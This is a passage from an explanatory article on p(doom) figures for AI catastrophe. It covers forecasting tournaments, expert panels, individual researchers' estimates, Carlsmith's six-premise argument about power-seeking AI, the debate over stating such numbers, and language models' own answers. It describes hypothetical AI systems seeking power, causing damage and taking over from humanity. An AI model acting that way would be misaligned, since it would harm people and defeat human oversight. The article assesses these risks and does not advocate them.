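The effect was so small partly because the sceptics gave the event only about a 1% chance. If it did happen, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still close less than one point of a gap of more than 20 points. If it did not happen, the concerned group would become less worried, but their estimate would remain far above the sceptics'. The groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or actual demonstrations of AI seeking power.

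### Base rates and longer horizons

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the case at hand. Rosenberg and colleagues found a related habit among the sceptics, who tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started instead from the extinction of many less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans spread to new continents. Because the groups disagreed about which part of the past resembles advanced AI, a base rate could not settle their dispute. This explanation fits the evidence better than a lack of engagement does, though it is harder to test.

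Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expected centuries to pass between AI becoming able to do most cognitive work and AI gaining the power to decide humanity's future.

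This helps explain why the groups' estimates for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How accurate the forecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The institute puts the total at 172, presumably because it counts the parts of each question separately. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

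| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results were not independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence, which is closer to that of one or two surprises.

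Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' readiness to expect fast change made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports the superforecasters' preference for base rates, although many of the questions concerned things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

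The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. This removes one reason to side with the superforecasters, which is that their skill on short-term questions should carry over to questions about extinction. It also weakens the case for the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores, because forecasters who were more accurate about real events did not tend to give lower estimates. But it doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either.

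The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress suggest that they should raise their estimates somewhat. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, so correcting their timelines would still leave their estimates well below those of the AI experts. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

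### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT recorded opinions up to October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025, the institute started regular surveys to track how views change among AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP.

In spring 2026 the panel again forecast, as it had in its first survey, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80%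 chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so on this question superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for separate estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI under different rates of AI progress up to 2030, using almost the same definition of catastrophe as the XPT. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians.

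| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert also forecast a benefit from rapid progress, with American life expectancy reaching 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow.

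Calculating an overall probability of catastrophe would require weighting each scenario by its likelihood. In 2025, LEAP reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which looked like one such weight, but critics pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match for events. A forecaster can expect 23% of the panel to choose a scenario without thinking it has a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

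Even without the weights, the overall median for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, provided that each expert thinks faster progress raises the risk. The AI experts in the XPT gave 12% without assuming rapid progress. Four years of faster progress than expected is unlikely to have made experts less worried, so the lower figure probably reflects LEAP's broader panel. This is further evidence that the choice of experts substantially affected the XPT's results.

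## Personal p(doom) figures and the dispute over stating them

Most p(doom) figures that reach the public come from individuals, who state them in interviews, podcasts and posts without a shared definition of doom or time frame. In surveys and tournaments, by contrast, all participants answer the same question.

People published such numbers well before the term "p(doom)" became popular. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe or existential catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%. A commenter in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalls objecting that year, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists thought the risk exceeded 10%.

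"P(doom)" began as slang on online forums and spread quickly in 2023. In March, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, listed estimates from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to over 90% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone). Alexander's own estimate was about 33%. By December, the New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times the figure they would call techno-optimist.

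### One person, several figures

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, published a set of estimates in 2023 after seeing people misinterpret numbers from a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
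| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia, so more than half of it involves no AI takeover. But Grey and Segerie give 46% as his p(doom) without explaining what it covers. Alexander lists him at 10–20%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put 50% in its headline, a figure from a podcast on which Christiano also gave 10–20% for a takeover that leaves many or most people dead.

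Christiano advised readers not to defer to his numbers. He asked them to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might answer 50% one day and 33% another. He also assumed that people will try to prevent a takeover. With no such effort, he thought the 15% would be more like 50%.

These estimates differ in large part because some count AI takeovers that leave survivors and others count only extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and cause human extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 22% chance of takeover implies a 5 or 6% chance of extinction.

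### Carlsmith's calculation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* shows every step of its derivation, whereas Christiano gave only his conclusions. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help those plans. He assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

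| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
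| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the overall estimate the most. Carlsmith expects it to be hard to control exactly what an AI system aims at, but he also expects testing to reveal many problems and companies to have reasons not to deploy a system they can't trust. On the fifth premise, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina but far short of disempowering humanity, and people might respond to a disaster on that scale with bans they would otherwise never consider.

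The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, for example) doubles the product. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022, a year after publishing the 5% estimate, he raised it to over 10%. Faster AI progress alone could explain the increase only if it also affected the later premises, because certainty about the first premise would raise the product to just 7.9%.

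Critics argue that long chains like this produce answers that are too low, an error that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage because people couldn't control them, the next step might be much more likely than it seems now. And a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false.

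Carlsmith accepts all of this as a risk, and he treats his figure as a lower bound because of the last point. He replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is weak reassurance because he chose the new numbers after getting used to the old ones.

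*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a deeper complaint about which outcome gets broken into steps. It objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The researcher Nate Soares has a similar objection. Suppose that lasting safety requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the others. Then the chance of safety is only 33%, so multiplying the steps now pushes the estimate towards doom. Neither way of dividing up the problem is neutral, so a careful estimator would try both.

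In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues for lower figures. Bates treats the probability of each step as very uncertain, which produces a wide spread of possible risks, and concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. But the overall chance of catastrophe is the average across that spread, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should put the overall chance at about 10%.

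### Statements in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the leading AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger's own estimate of the chance was over 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

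Others soon gave their own figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his in a video that The Jerusalem Post described in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, taking Williams's from a news report. The table also includes a forum comment by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, and two older figures from prominent sceptics that Grey and Segerie list.

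| Person | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams (reported second-hand) | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Unstated | Unstated |
| Buck Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | Unstated |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | Unstated |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | Unstated | Unstated |
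| Yann LeCun, AI researcher (listed in 2025) | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undefined | Unstated | Unstated |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor (listed in 2025) | 0% | "Doom", undefined | Unstated | Unstated |

The order of the rows does not reliably show who is most worried. Shlegeris mostly agrees with Greenblatt about how deadly a takeover would be, so his 35% estimate for takeover implies about 9% for extinction, slightly below Hubinger's figure. Williams's estimate is for a world without regulation, and Williams may expect a much lower risk in the actual one.

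Many people with strong views do not appear in such lists because they give no number. Klainerman, a mathematician, gives no percentage, but he calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible and argues that no existing system comes close to sustaining its own improvement without human direction. Christiano also gave no number in September, when he joined OpenAI's board. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers can't tell from this how far his view has moved from his 2023 estimate of 22%.

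Figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words correctly but a few lines later describes them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. At a constant rate, 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade. Shendruk also defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

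A February 2026 survey avoided some of these problems because all 59 respondents answered the same question. They were attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause.

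Even this group disagreed about how to define the event. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after humans were gone. People who attend such meetings have usually already decided that the risk is worth devoting a career to, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas. The survey is good evidence of what that community believes and how much its members differ, but not of what AI researchers in general believe.

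### The case against stating a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have neither past cases nor a theory to go on, so they can only ask people to trust their judgment, which excuses them from explaining where the number came from. They looked at the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

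Part of their objection is that a government owes people a justification they could reasonably accept for restricting their freedom, and an unexplained guess does not provide one. They also expect the guesses to be too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI and partly because a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment in the AI safety community. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because the penalty is unlimited for giving 0% to something that happens but tiny for exaggerating a very small risk.

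Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a sound rule for making policy, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The 2017 complaint about 80,000 Hours suggests that public figures can also understate what specialists privately believe. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of their essay asked whether policies should not also do good if the risk is high.

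Harford (2026) asks what the figures are for in *The problem with P(doom)*. He argues that people often make predictions as small talk or to attract attention, and that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. His example is a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that people would want it in laptops and game consoles. Harford, an economist, is more interested in smaller disasters, where forecasters can check their predictions. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, has AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI causes the largest of these harms at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks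 from the smaller harms.

Shendruk more bluntly calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" that gets its authority from the reputation of whoever states it. She thinks it distracts from harms that are already happening, such as deepfake fraud, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. The database shows that those harms deserve attention, but not that people would pay more attention to them if researchers stopped talking about extinction.

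### The case for stating one

Defenders of stating p(doom) figures reply that people make these guesses whether or not they write them down. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This claim is also a forecast, and she asks how large the increase would be.

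Stating the risk as a number makes it easier to find where people disagree. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The second would update less because they had given such an attack an 80% chance, while the first had given it 1%. They can therefore debate how likely such an attack is, a disagreement that could be settled within years.

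The first person's figure in the example is also ten times too low. If there is a 1% chance of the attack, and the risk afterwards would be one in a thousand, then the risk today must be at least one in 100,000. No one could have caught this mistake if both people had called the risk "very small" or "serious".

Hickman also values forecasts as a record of changing opinion. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Estimates of AI risk can likewise show whether informed people are becoming more or less worried, although the Ukraine forecasters had troop movements to watch and got their answer within weeks.

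Rough numbers are most useful against confident dismissal. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that even a 5% estimate means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is claiming far more confidence, and to get that figure from Carlsmith's six premises they would have to give them an average probability of about 10% each, or nearly rule one out. They may have good reasons, but they need to say which premise they reject and why. Treating the risk as negligible requires an argument, just as treating it as large does, though this doesn't establish that the risk is 5% or 10%.

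In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026), a mathematician and Fields medallist, attempts this kind of reasoning without settling on a figure. Until recently he had worried more about climate change. He thinks of the debate as layers: the objections that occur to people when they first hear about the risk, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. His main objection had been that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, but he came to see that this belonged to the first layer. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

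Gowers does use one probability. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation requires an estimate of how much an action would change the risk, but not of the total risk. The change is usually more relevant to someone deciding what to work on, although it is no easier to estimate.

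### What language models answer

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the general AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, asked word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median was 10%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who had answered the same question. The models' answers also varied much less, with the middle 90% of models giving between 3.5% and 15.8% and the middle 90% of researchers between 0% and 70%.

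More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were no higher than older models', but they varied less from model to model. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the stated upper bounds. The models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

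Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. The models learned from text that includes published surveys and p(doom) figures, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If their answers are an average of what people have written, adjusted by each company's training, that would also explain why they are so close. Someone who asks several chatbots could therefore believe there is a consensus that does not exist among humans. Kauk suggests testing this by training models on text without the published estimates and seeing whether they still answer 10%.
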